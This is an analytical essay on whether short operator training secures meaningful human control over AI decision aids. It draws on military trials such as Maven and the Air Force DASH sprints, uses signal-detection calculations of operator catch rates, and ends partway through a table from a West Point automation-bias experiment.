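# What fast operator onboarding reveals and hides about meaningful human control

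## What human control requires of an operator

A decision aid is software that recommends an answer or an action, and the operator is the person who accepts, changes or rejects that recommendation. Radiologists use such aids to look for bleeding in head scans, pilots use them to avoid other aircraft, and soldiers use them to sort surveillance video. Onboarding is the training and practice an operator gets before real work, and it can be short. Stenson (2026) reported in *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* that the US Army was planning an eight-hour course for soldiers who run Maven, an AI tool that processes battlefield imagery.

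A soldier might finish a course of about that length one day and, the next, see a system of this kind mark a truck in a drone video as a rocket launcher and recommend it as a target. The soldier did well on the practice cases, knows the screens, and can accept or reject the recommendation. But the model may have been trained on desert footage, while this truck stands in snow, or the launcher may be a plywood decoy. Whether the soldier controls the decision or merely completes it depends on what the soldier can notice in the next minute or so, and speed on the practice cases is poor evidence of that.

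### Approving and vetoing

With a decision aid, the process produces no decision without a person. Baum and Laux (2026) call this arrangement a gate in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. For example, a judge who receives a software score for the risk of reoffending must still decide on the sentence. Baum and Laux contrast the gate with a switch, where the system goes ahead by default and a person may step in to prevent or change the result. The line between the two falls between levels 5 and 6 of an older scale of automation. At level 5, the computer carries out a suggestion only if the person approves. At level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto and goes ahead if they don't respond.

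Autonomous weapons go further and identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, according to the United Nations description repeated in JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

Baum and Laux argue that decision aids can raise a problem of control even when a human signs off on everything. An operator who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without judging any of them, is necessary to the process but provides no oversight. They also see a conflict in the job itself, because the operator takes part in the process and is also supposed to check it from outside. Taking part keeps the operator engaged and familiar with the work, but it can reduce the operator's critical distance. Where nobody else can do the checking on the spot, they suggest that a second person, higher up, review the pattern of decisions. This review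 can improve later decisions, but it comes too late to change the current one.

### Where "meaningful human control" comes from

The phrase "meaningful human control" began in the debate over autonomous weapons. *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by the British campaign group Article 36, responded to a UK government promise that the operation of weapons would always remain under human control. The group thought this promise was too easy to keep because some human sets the parameters of every mission, even one in which the weapon picks its own targets, so "human control" alone rules out almost nothing. A Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step" and as possibly lawful.

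Article 36 added the word "meaningful" to "human control" and tied that control to individual attacks. It required that the operator and the planners have adequate information, that a human take a positive action to start the attack, and that the people who assess the information and carry out the attack be accountable for the outcome. The information includes why any specific object "has been suggested as a target", which already describes a person working with a decision aid. A later briefing, Article 36 (2015), said that, at a minimum, control has to be more than a person pressing a button when a computer instructs them to.

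The idea spread quickly and became a major theme of the first UN meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014, which delegations from 87 countries attended, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous weapon systems, international law and meaningful human control*. More than twelve years later, in November 2026, a review conference in Geneva failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, JURIST reported. The conference gave an expert group two years to draft an instrument but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

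### Tracking and tracing

The best-known attempt to define meaningful human control comes from philosophy. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, which holds people responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with agoraphobia may see a stranger outside who needs help and recognise the reason to go out, but the phobia stops them from acting on it. The paper extends the process to include machines, so the operator, software and interface together must respond to reasons. It sets out two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

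One condition for meaningful human control is tracking, which requires the whole arrangement to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts of the situation. A record of correct results is not enough, because the arrangement must also be one that would have responded correctly if the facts had been different. For example, a method for detecting children at a target would have to indicate children if they were present and none if they were absent. An image classifier that told wolves from huskies almost perfectly failed this condition. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in them, and the classifier had learned to detect snow, so it would label a husky in the snow as a wolf.

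In that example, an operator who practised for a day on ordinary photographs would have watched the classifier succeed repeatedly and justifiably formed a good opinion of it, without ever seeing the kind of case in which it fails. But the operator is also part of the arrangement, so one who looks at the picture and rejects "wolf" restores the tracking that the software lacks. A flawed aid can therefore satisfy the condition only if its operator is alert.

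The other condition is tracing. It must be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person among those who design or use it. That person must understand what the system can do and what effects its use may have, and must also understand that other people may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail even when everyone acts in good faith. The programmers know the machine's limits well but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the machine, because they have had too little training or experience with it. Each group has only half of the understanding that tracing requires, which leaves a gap in responsibility.

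Strictly, this places no demand on the operator in particular, since one informed person anywhere in the chain is enough. A commander could in principle be that person, and allow the aid only in conditions where it is known to work. The legal scholar Mark Roorda defended a similar position, arguing that commanders who follow proper targeting procedures, such as NATO's, keep sufficient control of a weapon even when no operator takes part in the attack itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that control can work at a distance, but doubt that a procedure guarantees the knowledge it depends on. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on how much a general would have to assess beforehand, including whether the enemy could tamper with the software and how well the people monitoring it have been trained.

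The case for looking to the operator is even stronger for decision aids. A commander can restrict an aid to conditions that somebody foresaw, but the operator is the first person to encounter unexpected snow or a decoy the enemy built that morning, and often the only one to do so before the decision is made. If the operator does not know the aid's weaknesses, there may be nobody involved in that decision who does.

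An operator's presence does not by itself establish human control. In the context of automated decisions in civilian life, the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warned that adding a person to a decision process does not in itself improve outcomes, and that organisations should not use that person to deflect accountability. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the worst arrangement as an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it.

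### Whether anyone can test it

Critics have long complained that the phrase "meaningful human control" is too vague to apply. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, report that the United States has criticised it as subjective and ambiguous, and that it still has no universally accepted definition. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, pointed out that speakers often don't specify what should be controlled. Control over the weapon system, over certain critical functions and over each individual attack are very different requirements. Even Article 36 (2016), the group that coined the phrase, acknowledged that different actors had used it in different ways.

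The two philosophical conditions do not fully answer this complaint. Tracking requires sufficient responsiveness to the relevant reasons, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven admit that people can accept this condition and still disagree about which reasons are relevant and how much responsiveness is sufficient.

A better reply is to divide control into the separate things it requires of a person. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four requirements for an effective overseer. Causal power means being able to take an action that would avert the harm, which a broken stop button does not provide. Epistemic access means knowing enough, though not necessarily everything, to see that a risk is present and which action would reduce it. Self-control means being free to act and able to stay attentive, which may be too much to expect of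 anyone who watches an uneventful screen all day. Fitting intentions means wanting to prevent the harm.

Gaube and colleagues come closer to listing tasks. In their account, overseers detect inaccurate outputs, recognise failures, spot malicious manipulation and intervene where necessary. Overseers also make judgements about justice and fairness, which are harder to score because somebody must first choose a standard of fairness. The cues they should have available include signs that a system is being used in conditions that differ from those in which it was trained. Taken together, this work suggests four abilities to ask about separately in the soldier at the screen.

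The simplest skill is catching a wrong recommendation, as when the aid labels a truck a "launcher" and the soldier sees the truck on the video and rejects the label. Another is recognising an out-of-distribution input, one that differs from the data on which developers trained and tested the model. This is a different skill because the recommendation may happen to be correct. The soldier needs to recognise that the aid's good record in the desert is weak evidence of how it will perform in snow.

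The operator also has to recognise manipulated inputs, which someone has altered or staged to mislead the model, the operator or both. The plywood launcher may fool the soldier as well as the software, and because the opponent chooses when to use it, testing no longer predicts how often errors will occur. Finally, the operator has to intervene in time. A soldier who recognises the decoy ten seconds after the strike is too late to control it. Gaube and colleagues distinguish the operator's capability to intervene, which includes authority, skill and willingness, from whether the circumstances make intervention feasible.

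This reply is limited because an experiment can show that operators catch 60% of an aid's errors, but not that 60% is enough. Baum and Laux concede that there is no ground truth for "safe enough", so someone has to choose a threshold and defend it. Failure is easier to demonstrate. Operators who accept nearly every wrong recommendation a tester gives them clearly lack meaningful control, even without a finished theory of what it is.

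### Trusting too much, checking too little, refusing good advice

Automation bias, one of the main ways in which operators fall short, is the tendency to let an aid's output replace one's own checking. Sterz and colleagues quote a definition of it as using the output as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, the operator follows wrong advice, as when the soldier accepts "launcher". In an omission error, the operator misses something because the aid did not flag it, as when a real launcher crosses the screen unmarked.

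Complacency means checking an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. It concerns how much an operator checks, whereas automation bias concerns what the operator decides, and the two often occur together. Complacency may have no consequences for months if the aid makes few mistakes. Light checking is not always complacent, since reading every output of a nearly perfect aid twice may take attention that another task needs more.

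The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, rejecting an aid's advice when following it would give better results. Sterz and colleagues note that too little trust in a system, or too much confidence in oneself, leads people to override accurate outputs. So a trainer cannot simply tell the soldier to be more suspicious, because the soldier would make fewer commission errors but also reject more good advice. Whether that improves results overall depends on how many errors are prevented and how much good advice is lost.

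### Scoring the operator

Signal detection theory supplies those numbers. It describes how an observer tells a signal from background noise when the evidence for each overlaps. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to human oversight, with the aid's error as the signal. The paper separates sensitivity, how well a person can detect errors, from response bias, the person's tendency to report an error when they perceive some evidence of one.

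Two rates are enough to calculate both. The catch rate, C, is the share of the aid's wrong recommendations that the operator rejects. The false rejection rate, F, is the share of its correct recommendations that the operator rejects. Neither rate means much alone, since an operator who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate.

The theory assumes that each recommendation gives the operator some amount of evidence that it is wrong. For correct recommendations this evidence varies around a low average, for wrong ones around a higher average, and in the simplest version both follow bell curves of the same width. The operator rejects whenever the evidence passes a certain threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

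d′ = z(C) − z(F)

z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. If an operator rejects 80 of 100 wrong recommendations and 10 of 100 correct ones, then C = 0.80 and F = 0.10, so z(C) is about 0.84, z(F) about −1.28, and d′ about 2.1. If an operator rejected 10% of all recommendations at random, C and F would be equal and d′ would be zero.

The threshold, called the criterion, is the operator's readiness to reject. It can change while d′ and the operator's eyesight and knowledge stay the same. If the same operator becomes more suspicious and rejects 30% of correct recommendations, the catch rate rises to about 0.95. If the operator becomes more trusting and rejects only 2% of them, the catch rate falls to about 0.53.

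Two operators with the same poor catch rate may need different training. One looks carefully and has doubts but defers to the machine anyway. This operator's criterion is too high, and different instructions might lower it. The other has stopped looking at the video or never learned what a decoy looks like. This operator has a sensitivity problem, with little evidence to weigh, so urging more suspicion would mostly add false rejections.

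How much does any of this improve decisions? For a yes/no task, in which rejecting one answer means choosing the other, the calculation is short. Let a be the aid's accuracy. When the aid is right, the team of operator and aid is right if the operator accepts. When the aid is wrong, the team is right if the operator rejects. So:

team accuracy = a(1 − F) + (1 − a)C

With a = 0.90 and the operator from the example, the team's accuracy is 0.81 + 0.08 = 0.89. The operator catches four out of five errors, yet the team does slightly worse than the aid alone. The aid makes nine correct recommendations for every wrong one, so wrongly rejecting a tenth of the correct ones loses more accuracy than catching the errors adds. The operator improves accuracy only if C/F is greater than a/(1 − a), which for a 90% accurate aid means a catch rate more than nine times the false rejection rate.

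The table applies the formula to the operator with a d′ of about 2.1 at three different thresholds, and to one who accepts everything.

| Operator | F | C | Team accuracy, a = 0.70 | Team accuracy, a = 0.90 | Team accuracy, a = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| As in the example | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Trusting | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
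| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

With the 98% accurate aid, the operator who accepts everything achieves higher team accuracy than the other three. The skilled operator can do slightly better, at about 98.3%, but only by rejecting so rarely that the catch rate drops to around 0.22. An organisation that judged operators only by team accuracy would therefore rate highly operators who miss nearly four in five of the aid's errors.

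This measure of accuracy counts all mistakes equally. If a missed error kills someone and a needless rejection causes a minute's delay, a lower threshold is worth the loss in accuracy. The formula also treats a as fixed, but in practice a depends on the aid's input. If snow reduces the aid's accuracy from 0.98 to 0.70, the accuracy of a team whose operator accepts everything falls by the same amount. The team in the example drops only from 0.90 to 0.87 if its operator still spots errors as well as before.

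## What trials of newly trained operators measure

Organisations that give people a decision aid usually report how fast those people work and how good their work is, but seldom report the catch rate or the false rejection rate. The most striking results come from the US military, where small or newly trained teams have worked many times faster with AI tools than without them.

### Maven: an eight-hour course and a 20-person team

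The Maven Smart System shows drone video, satellite images and other intelligence on one map. Its computer-vision models put a yellow box around each possible target. The user can pick one, compare the aircraft or weapons that could reach it, order a strike and watch the effects, all on the same screen. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, reports roughly 80,000 users, up from just over 20,000 in May 2025.

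The Army planned its eight-hour course to keep up with this growth. Stenson quotes Mike Clowser, who leads the training plan, on the need to "deliver training as quickly as possible". Instructors spent a week in February 2026 learning to teach Maven. The hands-on course for soldiers will focus on using Maven in operations, so that commanders can make more informed decisions faster. The stated aims do not include finding Maven's mistakes, though the instructors were still developing the course in March.

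The best evidence for Maven's productivity predates the course. The XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters that deploys at short notice, developed its version of the system in the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Its staff practised finding, choosing and striking targets, first in simulations and later with live rounds. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reported that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the US cell from the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff and which many regard as the most efficient in US military history.

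This is an impressive result, but it does not come from a controlled trial. Probasco wanted to explain how the corps built the system, and drew on interviews and a visit to one exercise. The comparison is between a cell in an exercise and a cell in a war, and sensors and communications improved in the two decades between them. Maven may well account for most of the reduction in staff, but nobody ran the exercise without it to test this.

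The 20 people were also not representative of soldiers fresh from an eight-hour course. The corps worked with the developers in 90-day cycles, trying out each version in an exercise and asking for changes. Some of its soldiers noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather shifted, and helped the developers improve it. But these soldiers had long practice with the software and could consult the developers, so the Army cannot infer from their success how many of its new graduates would notice the same problem.

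Army leaders hope that units using Maven will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour, each one choosing or dismissing a target. If a cell of 20 shared these decisions equally, each person would make 50 an hour, or one every 72 seconds. If two people had to look at every target, each would have 36 seconds per target. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published Probasco's report, has since used the staffing result as a benchmark for what similar tools could do in ammunition supply and air sortie planning.

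### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has run trials with a clearer design, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Each lasts two weeks. The operators are air battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign weapons to targets. They first work through a simulated battle with their usual tools while software developers watch. The developers then write AI tools for one part of the job, and the battle managers use them in another scenario. DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* (2025) reports that developers keep testing their code in wargames that resemble the first run. The tools are therefore tested in conditions close to those they were built for.

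DASH 1, held in April 2025, covered an early step, deciding which actions are possible, permissible and desirable to take on something on the battlefield, such as striking or resupplying it. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that average decision time fell seven-fold when operators had the tools. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the humans alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. Henley, who works in Air Force public affairs, also wrote that the tools "required minimal training".

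Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment* confirms that the unaided run came first. By the second run, the operators had worked through a similar scenario, so practice alone may have made them faster. Practice probably cannot explain the whole gain. Even if it had doubled their speed, the tools would still account for a 3.5-fold improvement. The Air Force could have asked a second crew to do both scenarios without AI and subtracted that crew's improvement. It could not reverse the order of the runs, because developers needed the first one to learn what to build.

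The claim about minimal training needs a similar qualification. The operators needed little instruction partly because they had worked directly with the developers during the sprint and helped shape the interface by suggesting changes. Later users would not have that advantage.

Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the team behind the experiment, said machine errors were "on par with human error". If he meant the error rate, three times as many valid answers came with about three times as many wrong ones. An operator who used to make and check a handful of plans would have to find more errors in less time. Henley does not report how many of the wrong answers the operators rejected.

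In DASH 2, in July 2025, the tools had to choose the best available weapon for a target. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reported that they made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than human-only teams. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At one second per option, an operator would need 100 minutes to review what one of these tools produced in an hour.

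An operator needs only one good option per problem, so they don't have to read all 300 options, and they would have about three minutes to find it. This usually means looking at the few options that the software ranks highest, so the operator checks only a small part of the output, which the software has already selected.

The same release reported that overall accuracy was on a par with human performance, but that one algorithm's recommendations were valid 70% of the time. A single adjustment would have raised this to more than 90%. Two months later, Major General Robert Claude gave reporters a less favorable account. He said the software took about eight seconds to produce ten plans and the human staff took 16 minutes to produce three, but the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025).

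The errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a plan that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. A battle manager would think of the weather automatically, but the Air Force had not given the software any weather variables. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the unit that hosted the experiments, traced some inaccurate outputs to this omission, DefenseScoop reported.

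The published trials come closest to the question of human control here. An operator who knows infrared sensors and checks the weather could reject the plan, while one who learned only the screens might accept it because the weapon seems sensible and the target is genuine. Claude concluded that a human would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. He did not say whether the battle managers caught these errors during the runs or evaluators found them afterwards, and the two possibilities have opposite implications for training.

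### The best machine against the average human

DASH 3, in September 2025, produced the most widely quoted numbers. American, Canadian and British operators had to plan whole sequences of action, such as protecting a disabled ship. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reported that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. Only 48% of the human-generated plans met that standard. The human-generated plans took about 19 minutes, while the tools produced theirs in under a minute.

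The 97% figure comes from the best of seven tools, while the 48% figure describes typical human output. A fair comparison would be between the best tool and the best crew, or the average tool and the average crew, but the Air Force published neither. Picking the best tool after the trial also overstates its performance a little, since some of its lead may be luck that would not recur in a second trial.

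Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the team, acknowledged the other differences to Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026). The organisers deliberately took operators outside their normal training, giving them about 20 pages to read beforehand and an hour to solve problems that spanned several branches of the military. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews also worked without the classified networks and data they normally use.

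The winning tool's developers had made its task easier by cleaning all the data, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the narrative parts of the briefing into a form the software could use. That is a legitimate way to build a good tool, but the 97% reflects their preparation as well as the software. A unit in the field may not have a development team to do the same for its next briefing. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

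The trial's operators ranged from junior to senior, according to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, which is a strength because the result does not rest on a few experts. The human score is also useful because it shows that unaided people do not set a high standard, with more than half of their plans failing on hard and unfamiliar problems.

Weather again received limited treatment because the simulation could not fully include it. People introduced its effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. Evaluators could have tested the operators by announcing a closure after the software had proposed a plan and counting how many noticed that the plan no longer worked, but Henley reports no such count.

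Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output from the AI. The operators' trust in the tools rose during the event, and one lieutenant said that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" that gave her something to build on. Her remark suggests that at least some operators did more than click "approve". But if no hallucinations occurred, the event did not test whether the operators would have caught one. Even the best tool's plans failed in 3% of cases, and the published accounts do not describe what the operators did with the failed plans.

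### The 2026 trials

In May 2026, the Air Force combined tools for all three tasks in a larger experiment called MASH. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes a captain whose team first needed 50 minutes to an hour for one assignment and a week later completed five or six in the same time. The volume and quality of plans rose noticeably in the second week. By then the operators had practised more and the developers had improved the software, so this gain too has more than one possible cause.

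In MASH, operators had a second role that earlier trials had not emphasised. As "expert evaluators", they had to stress-test the AI's reasoning and report its limitations to developers sitting behind them. This is close to what control requires, and it shows that the Air Force wants its operators to find faults. But faults are easier to notice when operators are looking for them than when they are trying to finish a job, and Henley does not report how many they found or missed.

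In another DASH in July 2026, evaluators compared runs with and without the companies' tools and measured the operators' workload. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes scenarios in which the rules of engagement changed during a run. A tool still working from the old rules might then recommend a forbidden strike, so these scenarios could show whether operators reject bad recommendations. The Air Force's announcement gave no figures for speed, accuracy or rejected recommendations.

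### Beginners with an ultrasound probe

In a parallel case from medicine, AI helped beginners do something they could not otherwise have done. Scanning a heart with ultrasound requires holding the probe at precise positions and angles, which normally takes long training. In *Utility of a Deep-Learning Algorithm to Guide Novices to Acquire Echocardiograms for Limited Diagnostic Use* (Narang and colleagues, 2021), eight nurses with no ultrasound experience each scanned 30 patients, using a program that showed them how to move the probe during the scan.

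Expert cardiologists then reviewed the 240 scans. They judged 98.8% good enough to assess the size and function of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, and to check for fluid around the heart. They judged 92.5% good enough to assess the size of the right ventricle. Trained sonographers also scanned every patient without the AI, which gave the reviewers a standard for comparison.

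This is strong evidence that guidance can replace much of the training needed to take a usable picture. But the nurses did not have to interpret the scans, and a cardiologist looked at every one and could have recognised a poor image if the program had guided a nurse to a poor view. Rapid onboarding is much less risky here because the safety of the decision does not depend on the beginner noticing the machine's mistakes. The soldier who must accept or reject "launcher" within a minute has no expert to check the image.

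### What the numbers establish

The trials support the main claims made for short onboarding, which are that people can learn to operate these tools quickly and then produce more in less time. Practice alone is unlikely to explain gains this large. In familiar conditions, the better tools also match or outperform unaided people, so a commander who expected a battle like the ones in Las Vegas would have good reason to prefer a crew with AI.

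In the terms of the earlier formula, though, the trials mostly estimate a, the accuracy of the aid. Some also report the output of the whole team. Even both numbers together would not reveal the catch rate, because one equation cannot fix two unknowns. Suppose an aid and its team are each 97% accurate. The operator may have accepted everything. Or the operator may have caught 65% of the errors and wrongly rejected 2% of the good recommendations, which gives the same total:

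0.97 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.65 ≈ 0.97

To tell these two operators apart, the evaluators need a trial with some wrong recommendations and a record of what each operator did with each one.

A short trial of a good aid may contain none. If an aid is right 97% of the time and its errors occur independently, the probability that it makes no error in 20 cases is:

0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

In 54% of such trials, the operator therefore has nothing to catch, and one who accepts everything gets a perfect score. Another 34% contain exactly one error, which is too few to estimate how often the operator catches errors. With an aid that is only 70% accurate, like the weaker algorithm in DASH 2, a 20-case trial would contain six errors on average and almost always at least one. So improving the aid makes an ordinary trial less informative about the operator. The trial is even less informative if errors cluster. If they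 all come from bad weather, for instance, a trial on a clear day may miss them all.

A proper test needs many more errors than these trials are likely to supply by chance.

### Two operators

Even a trial long enough to contain errors can rank operators in the wrong order. Operator A nearly always accepts the aid's advice, with a catch rate of 0.10 and a false rejection rate of 0.01. Operator B checks and rejects more, with a catch rate of 0.50 and a false rejection rate of 0.05. The table compares team accuracy for A, B and someone who accepts everything, both when the aid works well and when it works badly.

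| Operator | C | F | Team accuracy, a = 0.95 | Team accuracy, a = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 94.6% | 63.4% |
| B | 0.50 | 0.05 | 92.8% | 77.0% |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 95.0% | 60.0% |

When the aid is 95% accurate, A is more accurate than B by almost two percentage points and would probably be quicker too. An organisation that judged its trainees on speed and accuracy would therefore treat A as the example to follow. But B is better at telling when the aid is right and when it is wrong, with a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.6 compared with about 1.0 for A.

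B outperforms A once the aid's accuracy falls below about 91%, and at 60% B is almost 14 points ahead. At that level, the aid makes 40 errors in 100 cases, of which B catches 20 and A catches four. B wrongly rejects only three good recommendations, compared with fewer than one for A. A trial run when the aid was highly accurate would therefore have selected A, the operator who does worse when the aid is unreliable.

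This calculation assumes that C and F stay fixed when the aid gets worse, and they may not. Snow that causes the software to make errors may also hide the truck from the operator, which would lower the catch rate. A run of obvious mistakes may instead make A suspicious, raising both of A's rates. In the example, if A's rates and B's false rejection rate stayed the same, B's catch rate could still fall from 0.50 to 0.16 before B lost the lead at 60%. Finding out how far real operators' rates move requires an experiment that includes poor conditions.

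### Counting harm instead of time

We can also judge these systems by what happens after people act on their output. During the 2019 raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's AI detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a man named Barakat, who said he was on his way home from work at an olive press. He lost an arm, and the two friends with him died. The US military rejected his claim of harm.

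A trial of the software would have scored that detection as a success because there was a vehicle. A speed trial that stops at detection does not cover the separate task of identifying who was inside.

Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm in war, tried to examine outcomes on a larger scale in *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026). The study covers Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven's image-recognition models in December 2017. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Airwars recorded 64 alleged US strikes in the two years before that date and 153 in the two years after. The minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

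Most of the rise came with the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a higher toll per strike, which rose by about a third to 0.52. A system meant to find more targets faster can be expected to lead to more strikes, so it could increase total harm even if each recommendation were as accurate as before.

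The study cannot show that Maven caused either change. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and the administration loosened those rules. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Each of these policy changes could have raised the number of strikes and the toll of each one, even without AI.

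Bot Mutiny also cites Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which puts the first models' detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. Those figures don't apply to Somalia, because the developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

The study supports the narrower conclusion that the Somali record contains no evidence of the reduction in harm that advocates of AI targeting have promised. It also provides little evidence about onboarding, because the counts don't show how the operators trained or which recommendations they rejected. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. To separate Maven's effect from that of the looser rules, researchers would need to know, for each strike, whether the software proposed the target and what checks the operator made before accepting it.

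## Catching a wrong recommendation

Even a full record of the Somali strikes might show that an operator accepted a wrong recommendation but not why. The operator may have skipped the check, checked the wrong thing, or seen evidence that the target was wrong and explained it away, and a log of clicks would look the same in all three cases.

### How an error gets past the operator

When the soldier from the earlier example first sees the truck, it already has a box around it and the label "launcher". People who begin with a suggested answer tend to stay too close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. The label also makes the soldier more likely to look for a reason to reject "launcher" than to work out independently what the vehicle is. A long shape under a tarpaulin could be a launcher or a load of pipes, so it does not identify the vehicle, but it also gives the soldier no reason to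 reject the label.

Looking for such a reason takes time. Suppose that a careful check takes 30 seconds and exposes 80% of the aid's errors. If the aid is 90% accurate, each error found costs:

30 / (0.10 × 0.80) = 375 seconds

That is more than six minutes of checking, most of it spent confirming that the aid was right. A soldier with 72 seconds per target will notice the time every check takes, but may never learn which of the unchecked targets were wrong. The temptation to skip a check grows when the check is difficult. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an aid more as its output becomes harder to verify independently.

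*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had mostly treated as separate problems, and traced both largely to attention. Complacency appears when an operator has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A soldier who also has to answer the radio and update a map will take attention away from the truck, because the software is already handling it. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it.

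Attention can also fail after the operator has looked. In some of the reviewed experiments, people opened the displays that contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. A soldier thinking about the next target may glance at the truck's wheels, which are wrong for a launcher, and not register the mismatch. This is a loss of sensitivity. Or the soldier may notice the mismatch but assume that the software has better information, which means the criterion is set too high.

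Researchers can track eye movements to see whether an operator looked at all. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study in which the AI sometimes failed to flag a cancer. In those cases, the share of cancers that the median radiologist found fell from 71% to 39%, and the radiologists looked less often and for less time. At least some of these omission errors seem to have happened because the radiologists looked less. But if the AI missed mainly faint cancers, which also attract less attention, part of the fall would have happened without the AI.

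A plausible error is the hardest to catch because nothing on the screen prompts a second look. An operator needs no training to reject an absurd label, such as "submarine" on a desert road, but the Air Force plan that overlooked the effect of cloud on an infrared sensor looked complete. Fluent text may make errors even harder to catch, since a language model can phrase a wrong answer as confidently as a right one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this a plausible concern but notes that none of the studies it covers tested it directly.

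### West Point cadets and wrong advice

Trials like DASH don't show how often operators catch a wrong recommendation, because nobody controls when the aid is wrong. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) solved this in *What is Human in Judgment?* by writing the wrong advice themselves. They describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point had to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, using three features: wing taper, wing tip shape and tail shape. They first did five untimed practice trials, learning after each answer whether they were right. They then did ten timed trials, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In the five easier timed trials the features were only partly visible, and in the five harder ones one feature was completely hidden.

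In each trial, the cadets first gave their own answer. They then saw a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could keep their answer or change it. The message described the source as either extensively tested and trained for these conditions or still in testing. The researchers chose at random whether a recommendation was right. In about one trial in nine, the cadets received no recommendation and their first answer stood.

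For comparison, Kahn and colleagues used 702 civilians from an earlier experiment with the same task. All were 25 or younger and had some university education. The main analysis covers the easier trials with AI advice, because participants in those trials could see enough to check that advice.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
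| Changed to the AI's wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change after correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
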